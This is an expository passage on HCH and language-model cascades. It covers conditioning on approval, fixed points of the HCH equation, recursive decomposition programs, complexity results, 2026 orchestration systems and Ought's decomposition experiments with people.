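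One example asks whether the members of The Police could perform lawful arrests. The model wrote that the members were musicians (probability 0.86), that only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests (0.96), and that the answer is therefore no (0.53). The Copper program returns "no" if all three steps hold, with probability 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53 ≈ 0.438, and raises an error otherwise. Fixing the second step as true with an `observe` statement raises the probability of "no" to 0.86 × 0.53 ≈ 0.456. If the program uses the model's stated confidence in each step instead of its token probabilities, the result is 0.504.

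The token probabilities still measure how likely the model is to write a text, not whether the text is true. Observing the second step doesn't make the model rewrite the third. Copper answers questions about a given trace, whereas conditioning a full cascade would mean considering everything else the model might have written.

Richardson and colleagues use the language to prove that raw likelihood penalizes longer chains. A chain's log-likelihood is its number of steps, n, times its average log-likelihood per step, m, which is negative. Suppose chain 1 has the better average. Its total is still higher than that of chain 2 only if

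n₁ / n₂ < |m₂| / |m₁|

In their example, a model considers whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car. The argument for "no" has three steps, with probabilities of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951. The argument for "yes" has two, with probabilities of 0.921 and 0.92. The average step is slightly stronger for "no", but its product is 0.79 and the product for "yes" is 0.85. By the formula, "no" could win only if it had at most 1.05 times as many steps as "yes", and it has 1.5 times as many. (The paper says that exact inference favours "yes", which is true of the two products. The program it prints tries "no" first, and would return "no" with probability 0.79 and "yes" with probability 0.18.)

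A cascade that ranks whole traces by likelihood would therefore tend to prefer arguments that skip steps. Copper lets a programmer combine the step scores in other ways, such as by averaging them. Richardson and colleagues say their tests of such rules are ongoing and give no accuracy figures.

### Approval and truth

HCH has nothing that corresponds to an observation. When Hugh asks a copy what the bridge would cost, the copy answers before Hugh judges the answer. Hugh can distrust the answer, ignore it or ask a follow-up question, but his reaction does not change the probability that the copy gave it. He could also ask the same question several times and keep the reply he likes best, but that would be his own decision at his own node, not part of HCH's definition.

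A programmer who wrote the same tree as a cascade might condition on the person at the top approving the result. This would reweight every answer in the tree by how likely it makes approval. Suppose a copy gives the true cost of the bridge with probability 0.9 and a false, much lower figure with probability 0.1. The town likes cheap bridges, so it approves a report based on the true figure with probability 0.2 and one based on the false figure with probability 0.9.

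| Subanswer | Probability | Chance of approval | Product | Probability given approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 2/3 |
| False | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1/3 |

Conditioning on approval raises the probability of the false figure from 1/10 to 1/3, although the copy is just as reliable as before. Two independent checks that share this bias would raise it to 0.69. If the program instead uses best-of-N, drawing ten subanswers and keeping the one with the best chance of approval, it returns the false figure whenever that figure appears among the ten, which happens 65% of the time.

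Conditioning on approval multiplies the odds of a true answer against a false one by the ratio of their chances of approval. In the example, the odds start at 9 to 1, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, and the odds fall to 2 to 1. If the two chances of approval were swapped, the odds would rise to about 40 to 1. Conditioning therefore helps when the verifier passes true answers more often than false ones. If it passes both equally often, the odds stay the same, however strict the verifier is.

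Some observations are close to ideal in this respect. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) try to recover a program that a user has in mind. They condition a language model's distribution over programs on examples of the right output for a given input. A program that gives a different output is certainly wrong, so the observation can never count against the right one. Their method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language-model agent working alone. The starting distribution limited the method, because the model's probabilities for different programs were poorly calibrated.

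The results are less clear with learned verifiers. Golowich and colleagues expected SMC to do better on maths when the verifier's scores were closer to the ideal ones, but on the ten problems they examined, accuracy was often higher when the match was worse. They suspect that the worse-matching scores, which were sharper, removed more wrong partial solutions but also some correct ones. Losing correct solutions makes it harder to reproduce their whole distribution, but does no harm when only one is needed.

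### Joint and nested conditioning

Conditioning can apply to just part of the tree. In *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014) used probabilistic programs to model theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. To predict what a friend will conclude, a person has to represent the friend's inference inside their own. A program can represent this as one conditioned query inside another.

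The difference from joint conditioning lies in what each probability is divided by. Suppose a parent node picks a question q, a child gives an answer a, and the child's own check passes it (V = 1). The two versions assign the pair these probabilities:

Joint: p(q) · p(a | q) · p(V = 1 | q, a) / Z

Nested: p(q) · [ p(a | q) · p(V = 1 | q, a) / Z(q) ]

Z is the probability that the check passes, averaged over all questions and answers, and Z(q) is the same probability for question q alone. In the nested version, the part in brackets adds up to one for every question, so the child's check affects which answer the child gives but not which question the parent asks.

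Suppose Hugh is equally likely to ask what the bridge would cost or whether residents want it. A copy's answer passes its own check 20% of the time for the cost question, because the figures are hard to verify, and 80% of the time for the question about residents. Under joint conditioning, the probability that Hugh asked about cost falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, because questions that are easier to answer acceptably become more likely. Under nested conditioning, the probability that he asked about cost stays at 50%.

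Nested conditioning is the closer match to HCH, where a copy answers using only the question and the help it requests, but nesting alone doesn't prevent the problem with approval. If the parent's query draws the child's answer and then observes that the result is approved, it reweights the child's answer, and the false cost again has probability 1/3. To keep that probability at 1/10, the program has to draw the child's answer first, hold it fixed, and condition only the parent's own reasoning. The program then normalizes the parent's step separately for each subanswer, which cancels out the approval probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9.

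This arrangement can also take far fewer model calls. Suppose a tree has seven nodes, each with a check that passes half the time. Joint rejection sampling that runs the whole tree before looking at the checks needs 2⁷ = 128 runs on average, or 896 model calls, to get one in which every check passes. If each node instead retries only its own step and keeps its children's answers, the average is two calls per node, or 14 in total. However, a parent's failed check then can't reveal that a child's answer was wrong unless the parent notices the error and asks again.

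## HCH written as a recursive program

HCH has no observations, so it needs only part of what a probabilistic program offers: drawing values at random and passing them on. Its definition fits into one equation. Write H(a | q, M) for the probability that Hugh gives answer a to question q when he can put questions to a machine M. The machine is itself a distribution over answers, M(a | q), and Hugh gets a sample from it each time he asks. HCH is a machine that satisfies

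M(a | q) = H(a | q, M)  for every question q and answer a

H depends on who the person is, how long he has and what tools he can use. Christiano republished one version of his definition on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In a comment on that post, Rafael Harth describes HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the person and the thinking time. An earlier definition by Christiano, quoted in *Epistemology of HCH*, gave the person a few days for each question and allowed programming, experiments and conversation, which changes H but not the equation.

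The equation is not a full formalization because nobody can write down the function H for a real person. One can treat the person as a black box and assume only that he is cooperative, intelligent and reasonable, but *Epistemology of HCH* points out that those words are about as hard to define as good judgment.

### From the equation to a program

To turn the equation into a program, replace "consult M" with a call to the same function:

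```
def hch(question):
    notes = []
    while True:
        move, text = hugh(question, notes)
        if move == "reply":
            return text
        answer = hch(text)
        notes.append((text, answer))
```

Here `hugh` stands for the person. He sees the question and his notes, which list the subquestions so far with their answers, and he either asks another subquestion or replies. A cascade with the same structure is only slightly longer:

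```
def tree(question, path="root"):
    notes = []
    while True:
        step = f"{path}.{len(notes)}"
        move = yield S(f"move {step}", question=question, notes=notes)
        text = yield S(f"text {step}", question=question, notes=notes,
                       move=move)
        if move == "reply":
            return text
        answer = yield from tree(text, path=step)
        notes.append((text, answer))
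```

The `yield from` line runs the inner call and passes its requests to the same outside code, so a single trace contains every string in the tree. The `path` argument keeps the names distinct. For example, "text root.1.0" is the first text from the copy that handles the root's second subquestion. Cascades may call themselves, so this program is a valid cascade, although none of the examples in Dohan and colleagues' paper do so.

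The two programs differ only in whether Hugh or a language model produces each move, and their control flow doesn't show whether the model is a good substitute for Hugh.

Both programs also leave out the person's memory. Someone who asks what the bridge would cost still remembers what he was thinking when the answer arrives, whereas `hugh` receives only the notes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* discusses this as a practical problem. If a worker's clock keeps running while helpers work, the whole tree has to finish in that worker's few minutes, which defeats the purpose of asking for help. If the clock stops, the worker gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to have a new worker take over from the written notes after each answer, even though this loses anything the previous worker didn't write down. This is much like a call to a language model, which receives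 only the text in its prompt.

### From one call to HCH

Ought's taxonomy starts with schemes that are too weak to be useful alone and adds to them. H is a worker with 15 minutes, and f(x, n) is a procedure that may call H at most n times to solve a task x. The simplest procedure hands over the task and returns the reply:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only what a person can do in 15 minutes. Iteration extends the time by passing the work along a chain. With three calls, it looks like this:

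f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost call runs first. Its worker sees the task, the number of calls remaining (two) and a placeholder instead of earlier work. Each later worker sees the previous worker's partial answer. A hundred calls add up to 25 hours of work, but each worker has only 15 minutes to read the partial answer and improve it. Selection-inference is close to this scheme, because each pass reads a growing list of derived facts and adds one.

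Recursion lets a worker make subcalls to further workers, who can do the same, up to a limit of n calls for the whole tree:

f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n)

Without the limit, this is HCH.

Ought illustrates recursion with the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The worker at the top splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and asks three subquestions:

| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is 300 * 5019? | 1,505,700 |
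| What is 50 * 5019? | 250,950 |
| What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? | 1,761,669 |

The worker then replies with 1,761,669, which is correct. Each subquestion goes to a separate worker who starts with an empty workspace, so only the top worker knows that the original question involves multiplying by 351. The other workers can split their subquestions further, for example by working out 3 × 5019 and adding two zeros.

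If the three helpers answer without asking for help, the tree has four nodes and a depth of one. The cascade version would draw 14 strings. Eight are for the top node, which draws a move and a text for each of its three subquestions and for its reply. The other six are for the helpers, which each draw a move and a text for their reply.

### Budgets

Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of computation is enough. That requires a rule for sharing a limited number of calls across a tree of workers, none of whom sees the whole tree. Ought gives each workspace a budget. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of the budget the helper may use, and the system deducts what the helper actually used when the answer comes back.

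Suppose the top worker in the multiplication has 10 calls left and asks a helper to compute 300 × 5019, allowing up to 4 calls for it. The helper consults one more worker and replies. This uses two calls, one to the helper and one by the helper, so the top worker has 8 left.

If every call costs at least one unit, budgets shrink on the way down, and a worker with no budget has to answer alone. This makes the HCH equation much easier to handle. Write Mₙ for the machine with a budget of n:

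M₀(a | q) = H(a | q, no machine)

Mₙ(a | q) = H(a | q, M₀, …, Mₙ₋₁)

Each machine depends only on machines with smaller budgets, so there is exactly one Mₙ for every n. HCH has no smallest budget to start from, so its definition may have many solutions.

### The fixed-point problem

A solution of the HCH equation is called a fixed point because putting M through H gives M back. Suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer. Then H(a | q, M) = M(a | q), and the equation reduces to M = M. Every machine satisfies it, including one that always gives true answers and one that answers "yes" to everything.

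A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, raised the more troubling possibility that the machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into giving the same answer, or might answer that God exists but that the proof can't be communicated. Such answers would confirm themselves, because the machine returns what Hugh would say and Hugh would repeat what the machine returned. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of questions and subquestions eventually ends. He wrote that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method happening to find the right one.

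Hugh doesn't have to be completely passive for this to happen. Suppose a question has one good and one bad answer, and Hugh always gives the good one when he thinks for himself. He does that 10% of the time. Otherwise, he puts the same question to the machine three times and goes with the majority. If the machine gives the bad answer with probability x, the equation becomes

x = 0.9 · (3x² − 2x³)

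One solution is x = 0, where the machine never gives the bad answer, but x = 2/3 and x = 5/6 are also solutions. A machine that is wrong five times out of six would perfectly imitate Hugh working with its help, even though Hugh never makes the mistake alone.

A question can also have no consistent fixed answer. If Hugh asks the machine whether he will say "yes" and then says the opposite, neither "yes" nor "no" is consistent. Answering "yes" with probability p = 1/2 is consistent, because it solves p = 1 − p. More generally, suppose there are finitely many possible questions and answers, and Hugh can ask only a limited number of questions. Then his answer probabilities vary continuously with the machine's, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one consistent set of probabilities.

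The same kind of argument appears in work on reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. According to *bounded oracle induction*, these oracles rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* limits both running time and query length. This leaves finitely many possible queries, which ensures that an equilibrium exists. But such theorems don't guarantee that the solution is sensible.

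A recursive program avoids the ambiguity because it has to build each answer from calls that have finished. Let Rₖ(a | q) be the probability that the program returns answer a to question q using calls nested at most k deep. R₀ is zero for every answer, since it allows no calls. As k grows, these probabilities never fall, and they approach the least solution of the equation. No other solution gives any answer a lower probability. The probabilities in the least solution may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the program never returns.

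When Hugh only repeats the machine, Rₖ is zero for every k. The program calls itself forever and never returns an answer. In the three-vote example, the program never returns the bad answer, but it finishes only about 10% of the time.

Hugh can avoid these problems by choosing his questions carefully. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, suggested that he ask only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, so that every chain ends. Vaniver suggested passing along a record of how the question arose. A copy working on C could then notice that A depends on B, B on C, and C on A again. A copy could also report that it made no progress, which gives its parent some information to use.

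### Pointers and strong HCH

In the multiplication example, every worker reads their whole question. This rules out some very simple tasks, such as sorting a list of a million items, because a worker couldn't even read the list in 15 minutes.

Ought solves this with pointers, short labels that stand for data. A worker who sees the question "What is #1 * #2?" could open #2 to find the number 5019, or pass the pointer to someone else without opening it. A book can be a chain of pointers, each of which opens to a few sentences and a pointer to the rest. In a cascade, the program could keep a long text in a variable and put only its label in the prompt.

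Workers can do a surprising amount without opening anything. To find the length of a list, a worker asks whether it is empty. If it is, the length is 0. Otherwise, the worker asks for the length of the list without its first item and adds 1. The worker never looks at the items, so the system can save these two workspaces and reuse them for any list.

Recursion or iteration with pointers can in principle run any computer program. In Ought's sketch, each worker carries out one step of a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can imitate any other. The worker needs to see only the current spot on its tape, with pointers to the rest.

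Strong HCH also has pointers to copies of the person. A worker can ask a copy for the size of an American football field and then ask the same copy, "What about a soccer field?" Each message produces a new version of the copy that remembers the exchange, and the old version stays available for a different follow-up. Real people can't be saved and resumed, so Ought would give the earlier notes to a new worker.

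Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) describes strong HCH differently, with copies that talk to each other directly and can read and write a shared external memory. Ought avoids memory that everyone can change, because it makes each worker's job harder to define. Without such memory, a worker should return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked. If a worker can also alter data that someone in a distant part of the tree relies on, the right behaviour is less clear.

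The original definition is now called weak HCH. Zhu warns that most people who wrote "HCH" meant this version, but Christiano had started using the name for strong HCH.

The difference matters for tasks that require a lot of learning. In the comments on his post, Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of work per person could go roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers. Counting the person at the top as the first level, that is about 1.1 billion days of work, or 3 million years. Cousin_it doubted this, arguing that no one can become fluent in calculus in one day. Zhu thinks that building up knowledge would be hard for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where people could maintain the shared memory much as ants maintain a colony, though he was still somewhat confused about the details.

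### Finding mistakes in the tree

Once a worker replies, the parent uses the answer without returning to it, so a mistake can spread upwards. Ought considered keeping every workspace open for later improvement. If someone corrected the cost of steel, the system would mark the bridge estimate as out of date, and a worker would revise it. New information could then change earlier work, as conditioning does in a cascade, but a person would edit an answer, whereas conditioning uses an algorithm to reweight whole runs. Ought had no settled rule for deciding which workspace to revise next.

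The tree as a whole can go wrong even when every step looks reasonable to the worker taking it. Ought therefore suggests a "reflect" command, which gives a worker a pointer to the whole tree of questions and answers. The worker can then have helpers examine the tree, for example to check whether some part of the computation ran a huge search. The tree serves as a trace here, although none of the cascades that Dohan and colleagues present reads its own trace.

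Inspecting a large tree is itself a large task, so it has to be split among people who each see a small part. Ought acknowledges that a system might already need to be good at splitting tasks this way before reflection could help it.

### Which problems the tree can solve

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worked out how powerful HCH would be under two strong assumptions. The first is that the person can carry out any strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The second is that training has reached its optimum, so the model satisfies the HCH equation exactly. Under these assumptions, a version of HCH reaches a class of problems if, for each problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes every model satisfying the equation answer correctly.

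In the proofs, Hugh simulates a Turing machine, which has an internal state and a head that moves along a tape of symbols. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, updates its state and moves the head by at most one cell.

Hubinger's first strategy for weak HCH was to write a Turing machine's state and its whole tape into the question. Hugh works out one step, asks the model what happens from there, and passes the answer back. The tape has to fit into the question, so the strategy covers only PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

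A follow-up proof avoids writing out the tape. Hugh and his copies ask only two kinds of question:

- **State:** What are the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step i?
- **Cell:** What is the symbol j cells away from the head after step i?

To answer a question about the state after step i, Hugh asks for the state, the symbol under the head and its two neighbours after step i − 1, then applies the machine's rule. For a question about a cell, he works out how the head moved and finds what was in the same cell one step earlier, allowing for any symbol the machine has just written there. At step 0 he answers from the starting tape. The questions stay short even when the computation is very long, because a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. Weak HCH can therefore solve the problems in EXP, the class that a computer can solve in exponential time.

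Pointers also remove the limit on memory. Hugh can store the tape as two chains of labels, one running left from the head and one running right, and each step takes him about the same short time. This lets strong HCH solve every decidable problem, meaning any that some program always solves in finite time.

Requiring the program to finish is another way of requiring the recursion to be well-founded. If the simulated machine ran forever, each copy would repeat the next copy's answer without end, so a model could give any answer and still satisfy the equation.

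One commenter objected that nobody can build the optimal model in these proofs, because it would have to solve problems outside P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The commenter argued that safety arguments for amplification assume such a model, so they wouldn't show that a model anyone could train is safe. Hubinger accepted that conclusions about the optimal model don't necessarily apply to real ones. He didn't see this as necessarily bad news for amplification, since it means that people need guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal. Another commenter valued the proofs as a basic check, like proving that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions before adapting it to real ones.

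The assumption about the person is also unrealistic, because people can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. And since each strategy simulates a program that already solves the problem, the proofs don't show that Hugh could discover such a program.

They also make little use of Hugh's judgment, the reason for having a person in the tree. A worker who looks up a symbol and applies a rule does not know what the computation is for. Zhu lists this among the main open problems in Christiano's research, asking whether amplification can handle every task without becoming an AI "built out of human transistors".

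### HCH with an actual predictor

For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ, one of his buildable versions of HCH, as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The equation becomes

M(· | q) = P's prediction of H(· | q, M)

This version of HCH is the closest to a cascade, because a programmer can now sample from M. P could be a language model.

The `tree` program, however, uses a model to choose each of Hugh's moves and then runs the subcalls, while HCHᴾ predicts Hugh's final answer directly. Running HCHᴾ can take a single model call, like the basic question-answering cascade, and the subquestions appear only in the definition of what P is supposed to predict.

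Christiano points out that HCHᴾ also differs from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P would have to predict the output of an unlimited tree that nobody has ever observed. For HCHᴾ, a real person can consult the current predictor and write down an answer, which becomes a training example for P. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to implement.

Harth describes how one might build HCHᴾ in stages. First, P learns to predict the person working alone, then the person helped by that first predictor, and so on. Each stage needs its own training, so reaching HCHᴾ exactly would take infinitely many stages.

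HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, since every answer is one of P's predictions. Christiano hoped it would be equally capable and still reflect the person's considered judgment, but he didn't know whether to expect either. He intuitively thought HCHᴾ would probably fall short of P's full capabilities. He was more optimistic about max-HCHᴬ, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm A searches for the output that a person with the same kind of help would rate most highly.

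He also saw a tension between the two goals. If Hugh ignores every answer about the bridge that he can't check, the machine is less useful to him but also less likely to lead him to a conclusion he wouldn't endorse.

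## Who decides how the question is broken up

In HCH, Hugh decides how to break up his own question. If someone asks him about the second bridge, he can choose to ask about the cost first, then use the answer to choose his next question. In most cascades from 2022, a programmer fixed the order of the steps before any question arrived. The definition of a cascade does not require a fixed order, so this difference from HCH is not inherent to cascades.

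### What the cascades paper leaves open

Dohan and colleagues say in one sentence that a cascade supports "arbitrary control flow and recursion", but the programs they show only make a few calls in a fixed order or repeat the same calls in a loop.

Even there, the model's output determines some of this. The model can end the selection-inference loop early, and in Twenty Questions it writes most of each question Bob asks. These questions are subquestions in the ordinary sense, since each is meant to narrow down what Alice's concept is.

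The programs people were writing in 2022 had a fixed structure, but cascades don't require one. The recursive `tree` program is a cascade, and it lets the model choose every subquestion.

### How much the model can choose

A language model can take over these decisions by degrees:

| Program | What the programmer fixes | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The number and order of the calls | The text of each reply |
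| Selection-inference loop | The calls in each pass and the maximum number of passes | Which facts to use and when to stop |
| Recursive `tree` program | The rule that each node either asks or replies | The subquestions, their number and how to combine the answers |
| Program written by a model | The instructions and the programming language | The whole structure |

HCH corresponds to the third row, with Hugh in the model's place. The fourth row gives the model more control over the structure but requires it to commit to a plan earlier. A written program can include a question about government grants in case the bridge costs more than the town can afford, but only if its author foresaw this. Hugh can think of grants after he reads what the bridge would cost.

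Timing also matters within the third row. The first recursive question-answerer in Ought's Primer asks all its subquestions in parallel, so none can depend on another's answer. In a later exercise, Ought's *Amplification Revisited*, readers change the program so that the model picks its next step from several kinds of action and asks its subquestions one at a time. This is closer to how Hugh works.

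Early models were poor at choosing subquestions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an attempt to train GPT-2 to break up estimation problems, such as how many cells are in an adult frog. The human solution divided the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time on questions held back from training. This figure probably understates its ability, because a decomposition can differ from the human one and still be good. A second GPT-2 system split up questions about films, rivers and schools, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

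Even with good subquestions, someone still has to combine the answers. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that when a model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Having the model write out follow-up questions and answer them narrowed this gap.

### Repairing a decomposition by hand

Reppert and colleagues left the decomposition to the programmer and developed a method for improving its steps, called iterated decomposition. The programmer starts with a very simple program, runs it on examples with known answers, and looks through the traces of the failures to find the step that went wrong. The programmer then fixes that step by splitting it further or giving it more context, and runs the program again. Ought built a trace viewer, ICE, for this purpose because a single run can involve thousands of model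 calls.

They tried the method on three tasks that involve reading scientific papers. The first was to find out whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to list a paper's experiments and the groups of participants ("arms") in each, and to report how well each group stuck to the treatment. The third was to answer questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions about natural language processing papers.

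| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo: was there one? | 71% | 98% |
| Placebo: what was it? | 25% | 65% |
| Participants: experiments | 40% | 70% |
| Participants: arms | 55% | 86% |
| Participants: adherence | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 38% | 69% |

In the starting program for the first two tasks, a small model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, and a larger one answered from the top paragraph alone. The traces showed that all 14 wrong answers to the placebo question occurred because the ranking step had missed the passage that showed most clearly that the trial used a placebo.

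The researchers then wrote a decomposition that copied their own reasoning. One part identified the arms of the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. Another checked what each paragraph implied about a placebo and combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98%, but the traces showed that nearly all of the improvement came from checking the paragraphs rather than the trial arms, even though checking the arms was closer to how the researchers had reasoned.

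A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did nearly as well, with 94%. The search scored only 10% on describing the placebo, so the decomposition helped more on that harder question. That test had only 20 papers, so the improvement from 25% to 65% means 13 correct descriptions instead of 5.

Only 56 of the 135 arms had any information about adherence in the text, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored about 59% on adherence, higher than the starting program did. Extra steps did not always help. In one version, a step that removed redundant paragraphs before the model answered reduced accuracy from 61% to 54%.

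These results show that good decompositions exist for some practical tasks and that people can find them by trial and error. But Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers to check against. Hugh has no such answer for the bridge, and HCH is most interesting for questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Letting a model write the program

In the constrained-writing experiments that Grand and colleagues ran with their system, DisCIPL, GPT-4o (the "planner") wrote the programs that steered copies of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B (the "followers"). If a program crashes, the planner receives the error message and tries again. The researchers also give it programs they wrote for other types of task, but not one for the type it has to solve.

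The planner decides how to divide the writing into steps, what to check after each one and what to tell the followers along the way. For a shopping list with a spending limit, for instance, its program can subtract the price of each item and remind the follower how much money is left. The table gives the share of outputs that met all the requirements, using sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles for the steered model:

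| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B steered by GPT-4o's programs | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% | 99% | 82% |

The puzzles included poems with a fixed structure, grant proposals and travel plans. On the sentence tasks, the small model did far better with GPT-4o's programs than GPT-4o did when it wrote the sentences itself. GPT-4o is bad at counting characters as it writes, but it can easily write code that counts them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from moving work into ordinary code rather than from finding good subquestions. o1, which received no program, did even better on all three sets.

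The planner sometimes split a task in the wrong place. It strongly preferred to add one word at a time, even after seeing an expert's program that didn't. This caused problems when a sentence had to include certain words. Those words were improbable in ordinary text, so resampling after each word tended to discard the drafts that contained them, and adding particles beyond eight made the results worse. Letting each step run until it reached a required word would have avoided this. The planner's programs were also clearly worse than the experts' on the puzzles.

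In DisCIPL, unlike in HCH, only the planner chooses the structure. The followers fill in text and cannot delegate. Grand and colleagues note that one model could in principle play both roles, but they leave this to future work.

### Planning and delegating in 2026

In several systems from 2026, a model decides during the run whether to delegate. The main agent in *AOrchestra* (2026) can act on its environment, hand a subtask to another agent, or finish with an answer. Hugh has only the last two options in the recursive program. The model in *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) can answer an easy question itself, or write a plan that states which subtasks depend on which. Independent subtasks then run in parallel. In *E³-Orch* (2026), a model works in rounds so that it can plan ahead and still revise the plan. In each round, it sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks, reads the results, and decides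 whether to start another round.

*Uno-Orchestra* and *E³-Orch* both choose helpers from a pool of different models or agents, so the helpers are not necessarily copies of the model that calls them. *AOrchestra* also weighs performance against the resources a run uses, which can include time, money and tokens. In HCH, consulting copies uses no resources, so Hugh has no reason to settle for a way of splitting the question that saves them.

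The largest of these systems comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to create up to 100 subagents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. The person in Ought's thought experiment also has 100 helpers. The training reward combined task performance with two smaller terms, one for working in parallel and one for finishing, whose weights changed during training. The later K2.6 can use up to 300 subagents. Moonshot has not published the full algorithm, which makes these results hard to reproduce.

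Running more subagents at once does not necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares the number of subagents a model runs at once with the time saved over running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. According to the paper, to save time the main agent has to divide the work so that subagents don't wait for each other or repeat each other's work.

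People still influence how these models split up a task. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that directs helpers on programming tasks. The model chooses the subquestions, but a person has told it what a good one looks like. It should name the subproblems before it edits anything, and give each helper exact files, an exact question and an exact stopping point. It should also check what comes back, because a helper may have failed.

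### Ought's experiments with people

Before models could split up problems well, Ought was testing whether people could. In its relay experiment, from September to November 2018, each programmer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen it. The aim was to see what strategies people would come up with if they didn't have to use a tree of questions (Ought, 2018). The result was a chain like the iteration scheme in Ought's taxonomy.

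Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One programmer working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. The longest chain had 41 people working on one problem, and a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

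A participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Progress was easier when someone had already identified a job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that the next person could do without understanding the whole problem.

Goldhaber and Evans draw only a weak conclusion, that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They ran no controlled comparison, the effort was spread thinly over many problems, and players might have improved with practice. The relay also didn't test HCH's structure, since players couldn't ask a subquestion and wait for the answer.

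Ought's next experiments did use trees, but the trees soon became too large. Ought said in 2019 that this was one reason it stopped asking people to solve a problem in pieces and had them judge finished answers in pieces instead. A judge had to decide what the writer of a music review thought of the album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, proposed different answers. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each question, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way.

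Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played to win. Mostly they didn't, and the tactics that did appear were often useful only for this game. One tree had not reached an answer after more than two months, 42 subquestions, and 195 assignments for 22 people. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full-time. Christiano and William Saunders suggested that judges should always begin by asking the experts what procedure to use, which turns the choice of decomposition into a subquestion.

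In a later, simpler experiment, experts who had read a whole film review wrote the decomposition in advance. They made a true or false claim about the review and supported it with subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and the system accepted the claim only if every step seemed valid.

Ought (2020) analysed 49 of these trees. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Ought tuned the settings separately for each type of tree after seeing the data, and accuracy was then 65% for trees with only quotations and 69% for larger trees that also had subclaims. Under another setting, the accuracy of the larger trees fell to 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The results didn't show whether the larger trees were really better than the smaller ones.

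The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer had meant these words as insults to immature adults. Readers of the whole review could tell this from remarks scattered through it, but no short quotation made it clear. In another tree, the subclaims looked convincing but skipped a step, and the judges didn't notice. In both cases, the information was available but got lost when someone broke the argument into pieces.

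### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that such results were to be expected. His essay was deliberately one-sided, but its main point was serious. People are bad at finding ways to split up a problem that nobody has split before. Mass production and competitive markets show that good divisions of labour exist, but people found them for particular problems, often with a lot of money at stake. HCH needs someone to find a good division for almost any problem, and then for each of its subproblems.

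Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. He expects the contract to be worse than one written by an owner who also knows the law, because neither the client nor the lawyer knows which parts of their own knowledge the other is missing. Companies have long had strong reasons to solve this problem and still have no general solution.

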